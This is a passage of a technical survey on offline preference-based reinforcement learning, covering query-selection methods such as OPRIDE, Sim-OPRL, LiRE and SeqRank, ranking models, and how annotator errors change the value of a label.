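OPRIDE, the method of Yang and colleagues, replaces disagreement about reward with disagreement about value. The value of a state is the expected total reward from that state onwards under a policy that acts well, with later rewards counting for less. In their experiments, each step reduces a reward's weight by 1%, so a reward 50 steps away still counts for about 60%. Unlike a segment's total reward, its value also covers what the segment leads to.

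The method trains two reward models on resampled versions of the labels collected so far. The models share one network except for the last layer, which saves computation. An offline algorithm then uses each reward model to train a value function on the whole dataset. Let $V_1(A)$ and $V_2(A)$ be the values that the two functions give to segment $A$. OPRIDE asks about the pair with the highest score

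$$
\big|\,(V_1(A) - V_2(A)) - (V_1(B) - V_2(B))\,\big| .
$$

Suppose the first function gives $A$ a value of 10 and $B$ a value of 4, while the second gives them 5 and 9. The value of $A$ is higher by 6 under the first function and the value of $B$ is higher by 4 under the second, so the score is 10. If the second function instead gave them 5 and -1, the value of $A$ would be higher by 6 under both. The score would be 0, because the functions would differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect a comparison.

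This addresses the four-action example because a state's value assumes good actions from then on. Under both functions, the robot is expected to collect the 10, so uncertainty about the two actions that end the episode has little effect on the starting state's value. But the score does not exclude segments that show bad behaviour, so a pair of failures can still come first if the two functions differ greatly on how bad those failures are.

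The score also does not account for how predictable the answer is. If one function rates $A$ higher by 30 and the other by 10, the score is 20, twice that of the first example. But under both functions the annotator would almost certainly choose $A$, so the label would provide very little information.

Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter version of the method, which compares only policies that could still be the best given the labels so far. The practical version drops this restriction. When the stricter version can use only recorded trajectories, its error bound gains a term that shrinks as the dataset grows but not as more labels are collected.

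#### Guarding against inflated rewards

After the last query, OPRIDE relabels the dataset with the average of the two reward models and trains the policy. With ten labels, some of these rewards will be far too high, and the trained policy tends to favor actions that lead to them. Yang and colleagues therefore give future rewards less weight where the value estimates are uncertain. In each training batch, they lower the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 on the 30% of steps where the estimates vary most.

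If the next state has an estimated value of 50, an ordinary step passes back 49.5 of it and an uncertain step passes back only 35, so a mistaken high value spreads less to earlier states. But the adjustment is cautious only for positive values. If the value is -50, the uncertain step passes back -35 instead of -49.5 and looks better than it should. The theory rules this out by assuming rewards between 0 and 1, but comparisons alone don't determine whether learned rewards are positive or negative. Shifting the rewards so that they are all positive before using the method avoids the problem.

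The two settings also need tuning. On a task in which the robot arm moves an object between bins, the score was 93 with a discount factor of 0.7, but 72 with 0.5 and 75 with 0.9. Applying the lower discount factor to 10% or 50% of the steps instead of 30% also lowered the score by about 20 points. Other tasks were less sensitive. Yang and colleagues could compare these settings by running the policies in a simulator, which someone with only a fixed dataset can't do.

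### How much the queries contribute

Yang and colleagues tested OPRIDE on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. For each task, they built a dataset of 1,000 trajectories, 50 from a scripted policy with added noise and 950 from a version that chose a random action 80% of the time. A policy that copies this data moves mostly at random, so the reward should matter more than it would with recordings of skilled behaviour. Each method could make ten queries on 50-step segments, with scripted labels.

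Their most useful experiment trained every policy with the same adjusted discount factor and changed only how the pairs were chosen:

| Task | Random selection | Disagreement | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Button press | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Door closing | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Tap closing | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Peg insertion | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reaching | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
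| Sweeping | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

OPRIDE averages 25 points more than random selection. About two-thirds of the gain comes from peg insertion and sweeping, while button pressing and reaching improve little. This is strong evidence that the choice of pairs can matter a great deal, at least when labels are very scarce and contain no deliberate errors.

Disagreement did no better than random selection on average. The experiments with different numbers of starting pairs suggested that ten labels are too few to make an ensemble's disagreement reliable. But OPRIDE also depends on two reward models trained on ten labels, and it doesn't begin with any random pairs. Its advantage probably comes from measuring the consequences of the reward models' differences over a long stretch of behaviour, since two models that differ slightly at every step can imply very different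 values.

The adjusted discount factor also helped, but less. With random pairs, the average score over the same seven tasks was 58 with the adjusted discount factor and 47 with an older method that lowers uncertain rewards.

Yang and colleagues also compare disagreement about value with disagreement about reward, and lowering the discount factor with lowering the rewards. They present these comparisons as extra support, but the figures for the alternatives are identical to results already reported under other names, so they add no new evidence.

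#### Comparisons with other methods

On the main set of ten Meta-World tasks, OPRIDE averages 67, against 30 for OPRL and 31 for Preference Transformer, which uses a different kind of reward network. (The printed average for OPRIDE is 65.3, but its individual scores average 67.3.) The gap to OPRL is probably exaggerated. According to the description of the experiment, OPRL started with one random query and made three more in separate rounds, which adds up to four queries rather than the stated "total of 10". If the description of the rounds is right, OPRL had fewer than half as many labels as OPRIDE.

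Information Directed Reward Learning, an earlier method that also tries to identify the best policy, came closest to OPRIDE, with an average of 57. It didn't use OPRIDE's adjusted discount factor. Two quite different methods did well by selecting pairs that help identify the best policy, so OPRIDE's success is less likely to depend on some detail of its design.

The evidence is weaker from AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze to a goal. OPRIDE averaged 57 over six datasets, compared with 53 for Information Directed Reward Learning and 50 for Preference Transformer. On one of the large mazes, OPRIDE scored 27.5 ± 12.5. Yang and colleagues also did not test the queries separately from the discount factor on AntMaze, so the small gain could come from either.

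The OPRIDE paper also reports a trivial-reward check on seven Meta-World tasks, using zero rewards, random rewards and the negative of the true reward. OPRIDE beat all three on every task, but sometimes only narrowly. On a pushing task, it scored 59.1 and zero reward scored 57.5. On a football task, it scored 45.4 and the negative reward, which penalizes the desired behavior, scored 44.0. With margins this small, these two tasks can't distinguish a good selection rule from a poor one.

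In the more informative sweeping task, zero reward, which uses no labels, scored 29.0, random pairs 28.7 and disagreement 18.2. Ten labels on random pairs therefore did not improve the policy, and ten on pairs chosen by disagreement made it worse. OPRIDE scored 78.5, which shows that ten well-chosen labels could be enough.

The zero-reward scores are less certain because of an inconsistency on the pushing task. Implicit Q-learning, the offline algorithm in these experiments, should reduce to behavioural cloning when every reward is zero, as AWR does. Yet on this task, training with zero reward scored 57.5 and behavioural cloning scored 1.2. Different training settings might explain the gap, but Yang and colleagues don't discuss it.

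The method also does better with more than ten queries. On a hammering task, the score rose from 50 with ten queries to 76 with 20 and 79 with 30, then stayed close to 80 up to 100 queries. For most projects, that improvement would easily justify 20 more labels. The wait between queries is a bigger burden than the extra labeling, because the value functions need more training after each answer. The schedule runs from 10,000 training steps for the first query to 100,000 for the tenth.

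### Sim-OPRL: comparing imagined trajectories

OPRIDE can ask only about behaviour that somebody recorded. Sim-OPRL, the method of Pace and colleagues, instead learns a model of the environment from the offline dataset and uses it to generate new trajectories. Annotators then judge imagined trajectories, which no robot or patient ever went through. The method works as follows:

1. Train five environment models on different resamples of the dataset. Each predicts the next state from the current state and action. If their predictions differ, the dataset doesn't show clearly what would happen.
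2. Train five reward models on the labels collected so far.
3. For each reward model, train a policy inside the average environment model, with a penalty for going where the environment models disagree. The result is five policies, each of which would be best if its reward model were right.
4. Run each policy ten times in the learned environment. Among pairs of trajectories from different policies, choose the one on which the reward models disagree most about the preferred trajectory.
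5. Ask an annotator to compare the two, add the label and repeat from step 2.

Step 4 uses only 50 trajectories, which form 1,000 pairs whose members come from different policies, far fewer than the millions of pairs in a recorded query pool. But every trajectory comes from a policy that might be the best, so few labels go to behaviour that all five reward models score poorly.

During labelling, Sim-OPRL is optimistic about reward. If only one of the five reward models predicts a high reward for some behaviour, one of the policies will perform it, and the annotator can reject it. This partly restores the feedback loop that a fixed dataset removes. Sim-OPRL is pessimistic about the environment because preference labels cannot correct errors in its model of the environment.

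Once labelling ends, optimism about reward would be dangerous, since nobody will check the policy's behaviour any more. The final policy therefore maximises

$$
\hat R - \lambda_R u_R - \lambda_T u_T ,
$$

where $\hat R$ is the average predicted reward, $u_R$ is the largest disagreement between reward models, $u_T$ is the largest disagreement between environment models, and the two $\lambda$ values set the size of the penalties. As with OPRIDE's discount factor, the user has to choose these values without being able to test the policy.

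#### How many labels it saves

Pace and colleagues counted the labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is for a method that could collect new experience in the real environment. All figures are averages of six runs with labels from the true reward:

| Task | Random selection | Uncertainty sampling | Sim-OPRL | With access to the environment |
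|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (a small artificial problem) | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four connected rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random recordings | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |

Counting the labels each method needs is more practical than comparing scores after a fixed number of queries, because it directly shows how many labels a method saves. On the last three tasks, uncertainty sampling from the recordings needed 34 to 42% fewer labels than random selection. Sim-OPRL needed about half as many labels as random selection.

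Most of that saving came from uncertainty sampling, which doesn't require imagined trajectories. In the grid world, uncertainty sampling saved 39 labels and Sim-OPRL saved another 17. Across the grid world, the connected rooms and HalfCheetah, uncertainty sampling accounts for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the total saving. Someone who doesn't trust a learned environment model could keep most of the benefit by selecting uncertain pairs from the recorded trajectories.

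These results seem to contradict those of Yang and colleagues, who found no average gain from disagreement. The number of labels may explain the difference, because Yang and colleagues compared the selection rules with only ten labels, while uncertainty sampling needed 53 to 71 on these three tasks. That may be enough for the reward models' disagreement to become informative. It may also matter that the final policies of Pace and colleagues avoid behaviour whose reward is still uncertain. Nobody has yet compared OPRIDE with Sim-OPRL on the same tasks, so it is unclear which selects better pairs for improving the policy.

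Imagined trajectories made a larger difference on the small artificial problem and in a simulation of patients with sepsis. In the sepsis simulation, Sim-OPRL needed 225 labels, while uncertainty sampling needed 642. The method with access to the environment needed only 75. Sim-OPRL needed 150 more than that because its model of the environment is imperfect.

On the artificial problem, Pace and colleagues also removed parts of the method. Performance fell when they removed the penalty for uncertainty about the environment, either from the training of the final policy or from the generation of simulated trajectories. Without the penalty, the policies reach states that the dataset doesn't cover, and the labels go to trajectories that could never happen. The method needed more labels when the dataset was smaller and, generally, when the recordings came from worse policies. Perfect recordings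 were also a problem, because the reward models can learn little when every trajectory shows the same good behaviour.

#### What annotators would see

Scripted labels leave out the problem of showing imagined trajectories to human annotators. A program can label an imagined trajectory as easily as a real one because it only has to add up the rewards, but a person has to see the trajectory. Software can draw each predicted state of a simulated robot, but for camera recordings the model would have to generate convincing video. If the prediction is wrong, the clip might show a gripper passing through a cup, and annotators might mark the trajectory down for looking strange instead of judging how well it does the task.

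Imagined trajectories have an advantage when recordings are sensitive. Pace and colleagues suggest that a hospital could ask doctors about synthetic patients without showing them real medical records. The doctors would need to know that the patients are synthetic and have a way to report medically impossible predictions. But Sim-OPRL accepts only a preference for one trajectory or the other, so it would treat even a choice between two impossible cases as evidence about the reward.

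## Ranking several trajectories instead of comparing two

The selection rules so far get one labelled pair from each answer. But if an annotator prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, we can infer that they prefer $A$ to $C$ without asking. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a fixed dataset. Its method, LiRE, arranges segments in ranked lists and trains the reward model on every pair in each list. The annotator answers the same kind of question as before, so a fair comparison gives both approaches the same number of answers.

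### Building a list by binary search

LiRE starts with one random segment and adds more random segments one at a time. To place a new segment in a list of seven, ordered from worst to best, the annotator compares it with the fourth. If the new segment is better, the annotator compares it with the sixth, and if it is better again, with the seventh. Each answer roughly halves the number of places where the segment could go. If the annotator answers "equal", the new segment joins the other one in a group and the search stops.

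Placing the second segment takes one comparison, the third and fourth take up to two each, and the fifth to eighth take up to three each. A list of eight takes at most $1+2+2+3+3+3+3 = 17$ comparisons but contains 28 pairs. The gap widens as the list grows. A list of 26 takes at most 99 comparisons but contains 325 pairs.

The extra pairs add no information. If we ignore "equal" answers, eight segments have 40,320 possible orders, so knowing the right one gives at most 15.3 bits. All 28 labels follow from that order, so they contain no more information than it does. Seventeen answers about unrelated pairs could carry up to 17 bits, one per answer.

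The list does present the information in a more useful form. With unrelated pairs, 17 answers cover 34 segments once each, so a segment that won may be excellent or may have had a terrible opponent. In a list of eight, the best segment wins seven comparisons, the worst wins none, and the rest fall in between. If the network begins by giving all eight the same reward, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes a segment's total up by half a unit for each win and down by half a unit for each loss. The first pushes therefore range from +3.5 for the best segment to -3.5 for the worst, in steps of one, whereas with unrelated pairs every push is +0.5 or -0.5.

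Choi and colleagues call this extra detail second-order preference, because it indicates how strongly an annotator prefers one segment to another. It is only a rough guide, since ranks don't measure how much the segments differ in quality. Seven almost identical walks and one fall would get the same evenly spaced ranks as eight walks of steadily increasing quality.

Ranking also has two disadvantages. The same 17 answers cover 8 segments instead of 34, so a list is more likely to miss rare behaviour. The loss also counts all 28 labels as separate evidence, which can make the reward model more confident than 17 answers justify and so distort any uncertainty score computed from it.

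### The loss and the datasets

LiRE trains on the list's pairs with the same cross-entropy loss as before, but it replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with a linear one:

$$
P(A \succ B) = \frac{\hat R_A}{\hat R_A + \hat R_B}, \qquad \hat R_A = \sum_{t} \big(1 + \tanh f(s_t, a_t)\big).
$$

Here $f$ is the network's output for state $s_t$ and action $a_t$. The hyperbolic tangent lies between -1 and 1, so every reward is positive. Predictions depend on the ratio of the two totals instead of their difference. Suppose three segments have totals of 0, 1 and 2 under the Bradley-Terry model. The linear formula makes the same predictions when the totals are in the proportions 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The gap between the two best segments is then much wider than the gap between the two worst, which may help a policy distinguish good behaviour from very good behaviour.

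Choi and colleagues also built new datasets, because policies can do well on many D4RL tasks even with wrong rewards. Most of their tests use eight robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. For each task, they trained a policy by reinforcement learning with the true reward until it succeeded in roughly half its attempts, and saved every attempt. Policies trained offline on these recordings succeeded on average 86% of the time with the true reward, 10% with zero reward, and almost never with the negative of the true reward. Results on these tasks therefore depend heavily on the learned reward. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* has since used the same datasets.

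The segments are 25 steps long, and a script generates the labels. Each step has a true reward between 0 and 10, so a segment's total can reach 250. The script labels two segments "equal" if their totals differ by less than 12.5.

### How much the lists contribute

With 500 answers per task, the average success rates over the eight tasks were:

| Pairs used for training | Bradley-Terry formula | Linear formula |
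|---|---|---|
| Independent random pairs | 40% | 54% |
| All pairs from ranked lists | 46% | 75% |

Choi and colleagues' main comparison, 40% against 75%, combines the effects of the lists and the new formula. When lists and pairs use the same formula, lists add 5 points under Bradley-Terry and 21 under the linear formula. Almost all of those 21 points come from four tasks. The largest gain is on a task where the arm presses a button behind a wall. Lists raised the success rate on that task from 8% to 79%, above the 56% achieved with the true reward.

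Part of the lists' advantage may come from longer training. The 500 answers produced about 5,700 pairs from lists but only 500 independent pairs, and both reward models trained for 300 epochs. If an epoch means one pass through all the pairs, as it usually does, the network trained on lists received more than ten times as many updates. When Choi and colleagues trained for 5,000 epochs, independent pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula reached 57%, higher than lists had reached in 300. Lists also improved, to 75% with Bradley-Terry and 81% with the linear formula. Without a result for independent pairs with the linear formula, it remains unclear how much the lists themselves contributed.

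Longer training can't explain all of the lists' advantage, though. On the wall task, lists built from 100 answers led to a better policy than 2,000 independent pairs did with either formula. Those 100 answers produce about 1,100 pairs, so the network trained on lists had no more updates than the one trained on independent pairs.

The same experiments also test active selection on tasks where the reward clearly matters, which is rare. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, OPRL with ensemble disagreement averaged 43% with both 500 and 1,000 answers, while random pairs averaged 40% and 44%, so active selection gained almost nothing. (On a lever-pulling task, OPRL's printed score with 500 answers is 55% in one place and 96% in another. The higher figure would raise its average by about 5 points.) On the four tasks that Choi and colleagues tested with the linear formula, OPRL averaged 59%, random pairs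 49% and LiRE 73%. Most of OPRL's lead over random pairs comes from one task, on which its results varied widely between runs.

One of the researchers also answered 200 questions per method for a button-pressing task. With the linear formula, the resulting policies succeeded 43% of the time using independent pairs and 91% using lists. This is encouraging, but it comes from one task and one person, who knew the method well.

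### Wrong answers and ties

A wrong answer early in the search can put a segment far from its proper place. Suppose a new segment is better than all seven in the list, but the annotator mistakenly ranks it below the fourth. The search moves to the bottom three. Even with no further mistakes, the segment ends up just below the fourth, and four of its seven pairs have the wrong label. A mistake in the last comparison would reverse only one pair. When pairs are labeled independently, each mistake affects exactly one label.

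If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, all 17 are right only 17% of the time. But most misplaced segments don't move far, so by a rough calculation three or four of the 28 pairs would be wrong on average. That is about 12%, not much worse than the 10% for the answers. The bigger difference is that the pair errors come in clusters, because one misplaced segment produces several mistakes that all push its reward in the same direction.

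The list would not reveal such a mistake, because binary search skips any comparison whose result already follows from earlier ones, so the labels can't contradict each other. Repeating the first comparison in each search would catch many of the largest misplacements but use part of the label budget.

Choi and colleagues tested this weakness by replacing up to 30% of the scripted answers, chosen at random, with wrong ones. The success rate fell less with lists than with independent pairs. On the lever-pulling task, lists with 30% errors led to a better policy than independent pairs with none. One possible reason is that each segment appears in dozens of pairs, so a single misplaced segment has limited influence on the network. However, these errors were independent, whereas a person who consistently misjudges one kind of behaviour would misplace every segment that shows it.

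Ties make ranking faster because they end a search early. In the experiments, 100 answers placed about 47 segments in about nine groups, whereas a strict order would have placed only about 26. But LiRE assumes that if $A$ equals $B$ and $B$ equals $C$, then $A$ equals $C$, and this can be false even when the annotator makes no mistakes. Suppose the first segment has a true total of 100 and the second has 89. They differ by less than 12.5, so they form a group. A third segment with a total of 87 trails the first by more than 12.5, so it starts a new group below. If a fourth segment has a total of 99 and the annotator compares it with the third, the two count as equal. The fourth segment then joins the lower group, and the list ranks the second segment, with 89, above the fourth, with 99.

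Too many ties also remove the detail that makes a list useful. On the button-pressing task, lists did about as well as independent pairs when the scripted annotator treated any difference below 25 as a tie.

### Several short lists

LiRE's default is to start a new list after every 100 answers. Shorter lists cover more segments for the same number of answers, and a badly misplaced segment affects fewer pairs. Longer lists supply more context. Choi and colleagues varied the limit while keeping the total at 500 answers:

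| Answers per list | Pressing a button | Pulling a lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent pairs) | 37% | 70% |
| 2 | 59% | 70% |
| 10 | 54% | 70% |
| 20 | 65% | 93% |
| 50 | 71% | 93% |
| 100 | 67% | 96% |
| 500 (one list) | 78% | 99% |

The single long list did best on both tasks, but lists of 20 answers achieved roughly 70 to 80% of its gain over independent pairs. Short lists are useful for projects with several annotators because each question in a list depends on the previous answer, so people can't work on the same list at the same time. Twenty-five people could each build a list of 20 answers in parallel. But no pair would connect one list to another, so the reward model would have to link them through similarities between segments.

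Having one person rank each whole list also helps show when annotators judge by different standards. Suppose half the annotators rank three clips $A$, $B$, $C$ and the other half rank them $C$, $B$, $A$. The annotators then split evenly on every pair, just as they would if everyone answered at random. Complete rankings show the disagreement because only two of the six possible orders appear. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) uses rankings this way to learn several reward functions and how common each one is.

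Tournaments also let annotators work in parallel. In a Swiss tournament, each round matches competitors with similar records, so four annotators could compare eight segments in three rounds. The 12 answers wouldn't determine the complete order, but they would mostly compare closely matched segments. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) combines this format with information gain and reports better annotations than with random pairs when the label budget was small.

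### Comparing each segment with the last or the best

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had already derived extra pairs from a simpler procedure, SeqRank. In its sequential version, the annotator compares each new segment with the one before it. If each segment in a run is better than the last, the whole run is in order, but after a change of direction some pairs remain undecided. In the root version, the annotator compares each new segment with the best one so far. If the segments arrive in random order, with no ties, the methods yield on average:

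| Method | Segments from 17 answers | Pairs from 17 answers | Segments from 100 answers | Pairs from 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 34 | 17 | 200 | 100 |
| Sequential comparison | 18 | 23 | 101 | 139 |
| Root comparison | 18 | 29 | 101 | 192 |
| Binary search (worst case) | 8 | 28 | 26 | 325 |

With 17 answers, root comparison produces as many pairs as binary search and covers more than twice as many segments, but its answers become easy to predict. The 18th segment has only a 6% chance of being the best so far, so the annotator will almost certainly prefer the current favourite. The 17 answers carry about 9 bits in total, compared with up to 15.3 for the binary search list of eight segments. The number of derived pairs is therefore a poor measure of how much information the annotator has provided.

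Hwang and colleagues tested SeqRank while the policy kept learning and producing new recordings. On six robot-arm tasks with scripted labels, the average success rate was 66% with independent pairs, 67% with sequential comparison and 82% with root comparison. Sequential comparison produced about 39% more pairs than independent questions, but the resulting policy was hardly better. Root comparison may work less well on a fixed dataset, because a very good early segment could remain the best one until the end. While a policy is improving, its new segments are often preferred to the earlier best one.

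Annotators also liked root comparison best. In a study of 35 people, average satisfaction out of five was 2.2 for independent pairs, 3.0 for sequential comparison and 3.9 for root comparison. Participants found it convenient to keep comparing new clips with their favourite. Binary search may be more tiring because the comparison clip changes with every question.

With the linear formula and 500 answers, Choi and colleagues measured success rates of 75% for LiRE and 62% for SeqRank on their eight tasks. They tested only the sequential version of SeqRank, not root comparison, which had done better in the earlier experiments.

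### Asking for the whole order at once

An annotator could also see several clips together and put them all in order. The usual model for such answers is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best clip, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For $K$ segments ranked from best to worst,

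$$
P(\sigma_1 \succ \dots \succ \sigma_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(\hat R_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp(\hat R_j)} .
$$

If three segments have totals of 2, 1 and 0, the best one has a 67% chance of being picked first. The second then has a 73% chance of beating the third, so the correct order has a probability of 49%. With two segments, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry. For eight segments, it multiplies the probabilities of seven choices instead of treating the 28 pairs as independent, which would count the same information repeatedly.

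A complete ranking can carry much more information than a single choice. Ranking three clips has six possible answers, or 2.6 bits, while picking the best of five has five, or 2.3 bits. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five, which is consistent with their similar bit counts, and ranking all five worked better than picking only the best.

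Ranking several clips takes longer than comparing two and requires the annotator to keep them all in mind, so a fair evaluation of the two methods should measure time as well as the number of questions. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an interface that arranges clips by similarity and lets people compare whole groups. In an evaluation with experts, it yielded 87% more preferences than pairwise comparison. People could also choose what to compare, which may ease the cold start.

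Theory offers only qualified support for longer lists. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that earlier guarantees, including the one for Dope, don't improve with longer lists and can get worse. Their own analysis shows a benefit, provided the method selects informative items to rank. However, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, report that in Lee, Yi and Oh's experiments, breaking each ranking into pairs worked better than fitting the Plackett-Luce model directly.

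Katkuri and colleagues made the same comparison with rankings from GPT-5.6 Luna, an AI model that can judge images. It ranked three, four or five images of a robot arm at a time while the policy kept learning. Across three tasks and three list lengths, policies succeeded 52% of the time on average with the Plackett-Luce model and 54% with derived pairs. None of the nine differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the AI model answered the same number of questions about only two images each, the average success rate was 55%. A ranking of five implies ten pairs, so this is further evidence that more pairs don't necessarily produce a better policy. But each average covers only five runs per setting, and mistakes by the AI model could have hidden a benefit.

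Choi and colleagues also tried a loss based on the Plackett-Luce model. With 500 answers, it averaged 67%, compared with 75% for derived pairs, but almost all of that gap came from the task with the button behind the wall. Their version gave the ranked segments evenly spaced target scores, so it doesn't directly test the formula above.

### Choosing which segments to rank

LiRE is already partly active, because earlier answers determine which segment the annotator compares with each new one. The search doesn't use the reward model, so the annotator never has to wait for it to retrain. LiRE picks the new segments at random, so the uncertainty scores used to choose pairs could help choose these segments instead.

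Choi and colleagues combined ranked lists with active selection by training the reward models after each completed list and using their disagreement to choose segments for the next one. Compared with random segments, this improved the policy on two tasks and made it worse on a third. They suggest that disagreement may select too many similar segments that are hard to tell apart. Many of those would be ties in a ranked list. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still describes ranked lists and active selection as separate ways to reduce the number of labels. A diversity rule would be a natural addition to LiRE, since a list covers relatively few segments and gains little from near-duplicates.

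## How labelling errors change the value of a pair

Segments that reward models can't rank are often hard for people to tell apart too, so active selection can collect a larger share of wrong labels than random selection. Whether it still helps depends on how much information the errors destroy and whether they fall mainly on the pairs that the selection rule tends to select.

### Hard for the models and hard for people

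Information gain subtracts the ambiguity that labels can't remove, but only as much of it as the reward models predict. If one model gives a 0.95 probability that the first segment is preferred and another gives 0.05, both predict that the pair is easy to label, so little is subtracted. But the true probability may be near 0.5, because the two segments are nearly equal.

Suppose the true reward differences in a pool have a standard deviation of 6, and the labels so far have reduced the uncertainty about each difference to a standard deviation of 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators would pick the worse segment in about 9% of random pairs. For pairs whose expected difference is zero, which uncertainty scores rank highly, the error rate would be 16%. These pairs are still worth labelling because each label provides nearly half a bit of information. A problem arises if people make more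 mistakes on them than the model predicts.

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly selection by ensemble disagreement favours ambiguous pairs in a fixed dataset. Its scripted annotator declined to answer when the two segments' true returns were too close. On four simulated tasks, the annotator answered 13 to 32% of the questions that OPRL chose by disagreement, and 36 to 50% of the questions for a plain reward model, for which the paper describes no selection rule. The gap was widest on a hammering task, at 13% and 50%.

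### What a label is worth when annotators make mistakes

The earlier scores left out errors that don't depend on the reward. To include them, suppose a share $s$ of the reward models is certain that $A$ is better and the rest are certain that $B$ is. If the annotator gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, the chance of hearing "$A$" is

$$
q = s(1-e) + (1-s)e .
$$

The uncertainty about the answer is $h(q)$, where $h$ is the binary entropy from before. Of this, $h(e)$ comes from the annotator's mistakes and would remain even if we knew which models were right. The label is therefore worth

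$$
h(q) - h(e)
$$

bits. For an even split, $q$ is one half and the value is $1 - h(e)$. Here are the values for three splits:

| Split between the models | No errors | 5% errors | 10% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 80/20 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 95/5 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

When the models split 80/20 on a pair and people mislabel it 5% of the time, the label provides 0.49 bits of information. That is about four times as much as the label provides when the models split evenly and people mislabel the pair 30% of the time. A rule based only on the models' disagreement would choose the evenly split pair.

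If the error rate is the same for every pair, however, all the values shrink but their ranking doesn't change. The even split's relative advantage grows, from 3.5 times the value of the 95/5 split without errors to about five times at a 30% error rate. Uniform random mistakes are therefore no reason in themselves to prefer random selection, although they do make the reward models' uncertainty estimates less reliable. Errors concentrated on the uncertain pairs are a stronger reason to prefer it.

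The same adjustment works when the models aren't certain. Each prediction $P_i$ becomes $(1-e)P_i + e(1-P_i)$, and the information gain formula applies as before. For the firm split from the earlier table, with predictions of 0.95 and 0.05, the information gain falls from 0.69 bits to 0.40 at a 10% error rate and 0.09 at 30%.

Letting annotators decline to answer can recover much of the loss, because a skipped pair takes up their time but doesn't add a wrong label to the reward model's training data. An annotator who sees the right answer in 40% of pairs and guesses in the rest has an error rate of 30%, so an answer on an evenly split pair is worth 0.12 bits. If the same annotator can say "can't tell" instead of guessing, the average reply is worth 0.40 bits.

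Very easy pairs lose the largest share of their value when annotators sometimes press the wrong button. In the earlier calculation, a label was most informative at a reward difference of about 2.4, where its value was 0.44. If annotators press the wrong button 10% of the time, the peak moves to a difference of about 1.8 and its value falls to 0.18, while the value at a difference of 6 drops from 0.09 to 0.0015. At a difference of 6, an annotator who never slipped would prefer the worse segment only about once in 400 times, so that answer would be very informative, but once slips are possible it almost certainly means that someone pressed the wrong button. A rule that avoids ambiguous pairs therefore shouldn't choose the most obvious ones either.

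### One pair three times or three pairs once

A common response to errors is to ask several people about each pair and keep the majority answer. If each person is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong with probability

$$
3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 21.6\% .
$$

On an evenly split pair, this majority answer gives about 0.25 bits of information. Labelling three new pairs once each gives 0.36 bits in total, if the pairs are equally informative and each tests something different. That is over 40% more information from the same number of answers.

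Majority voting also discards the vote count. At this error rate, a 3–0 vote is wrong 7% of the time and a 2–1 vote 30%. Training on all three answers keeps this information and raises the value to 0.31 bits, still less than the 0.36 bits from three new pairs. Repeating labels wastes even more when annotators are accurate. At 10% errors, a majority of three is worth 0.82 bits and three new pairs are worth 1.59.

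These figures assume that equally good new pairs are available. At 30% errors, a second answer on an evenly split pair adds 0.10 bits and a third adds 0.09, whereas a first answer on an 80/20 pair adds 0.08. If only 80/20 pairs are left, repeating an evenly split pair is therefore slightly better. Labelling a near-copy of a labelled pair also counts as a repeat, because it gives another answer to the same question, so a project with a repetitive dataset can repeat questions unintentionally.

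Repetition is more useful when annotators differ in quality and nobody knows who is reliable. Suppose half of them are wrong 5% of the time and the other half 45%. An answer from an unidentified annotator is wrong 25% of the time and provides 0.19 bits of information. If we know which group each annotator belongs to, the average rises to 0.36 bits, because the model can give the unreliable group's answers very little weight. Identifying the groups requires giving annotators some of the same questions. On 20 shared questions with known answers, a reliable annotator gets about 19 right and an unreliable one about 11. Without an answer key, comparing annotators with each other gives similar but noisier evidence. Once their error rates are reasonably clear, the remaining labels can go to new pairs.

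Errors that depend on the pair can also reverse the result. Suppose one pair in ten is completely clear, answers on the other nine are random, and nobody knows in advance which pairs are clear. A single answer is right 55% of the time, so five answers on five different pairs give 0.036 bits in total. Five answers on one pair give 0.050 bits, because a 5–0 vote means the pair is probably clear. The reversal requires an extreme mixture. If half the pairs are clear, spreading the five answers across five pairs gives more than twice as much information as collecting them all on one.

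With other pair-dependent errors, labelling the same pair again does not help. If the camera angle hides the robot's gripper, all the annotators may misread the clip in the same way. Ten answers will then be no better than one, and the mistake will not show up in the vote because the annotators agree.

### Combining annotators of unequal reliability

When several people label the same pairs, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best annotator alone. For example, if three annotators have independent error rates of 10%, 40% and 40%, their majority is wrong 21% of the time, about twice as often as the best annotator.

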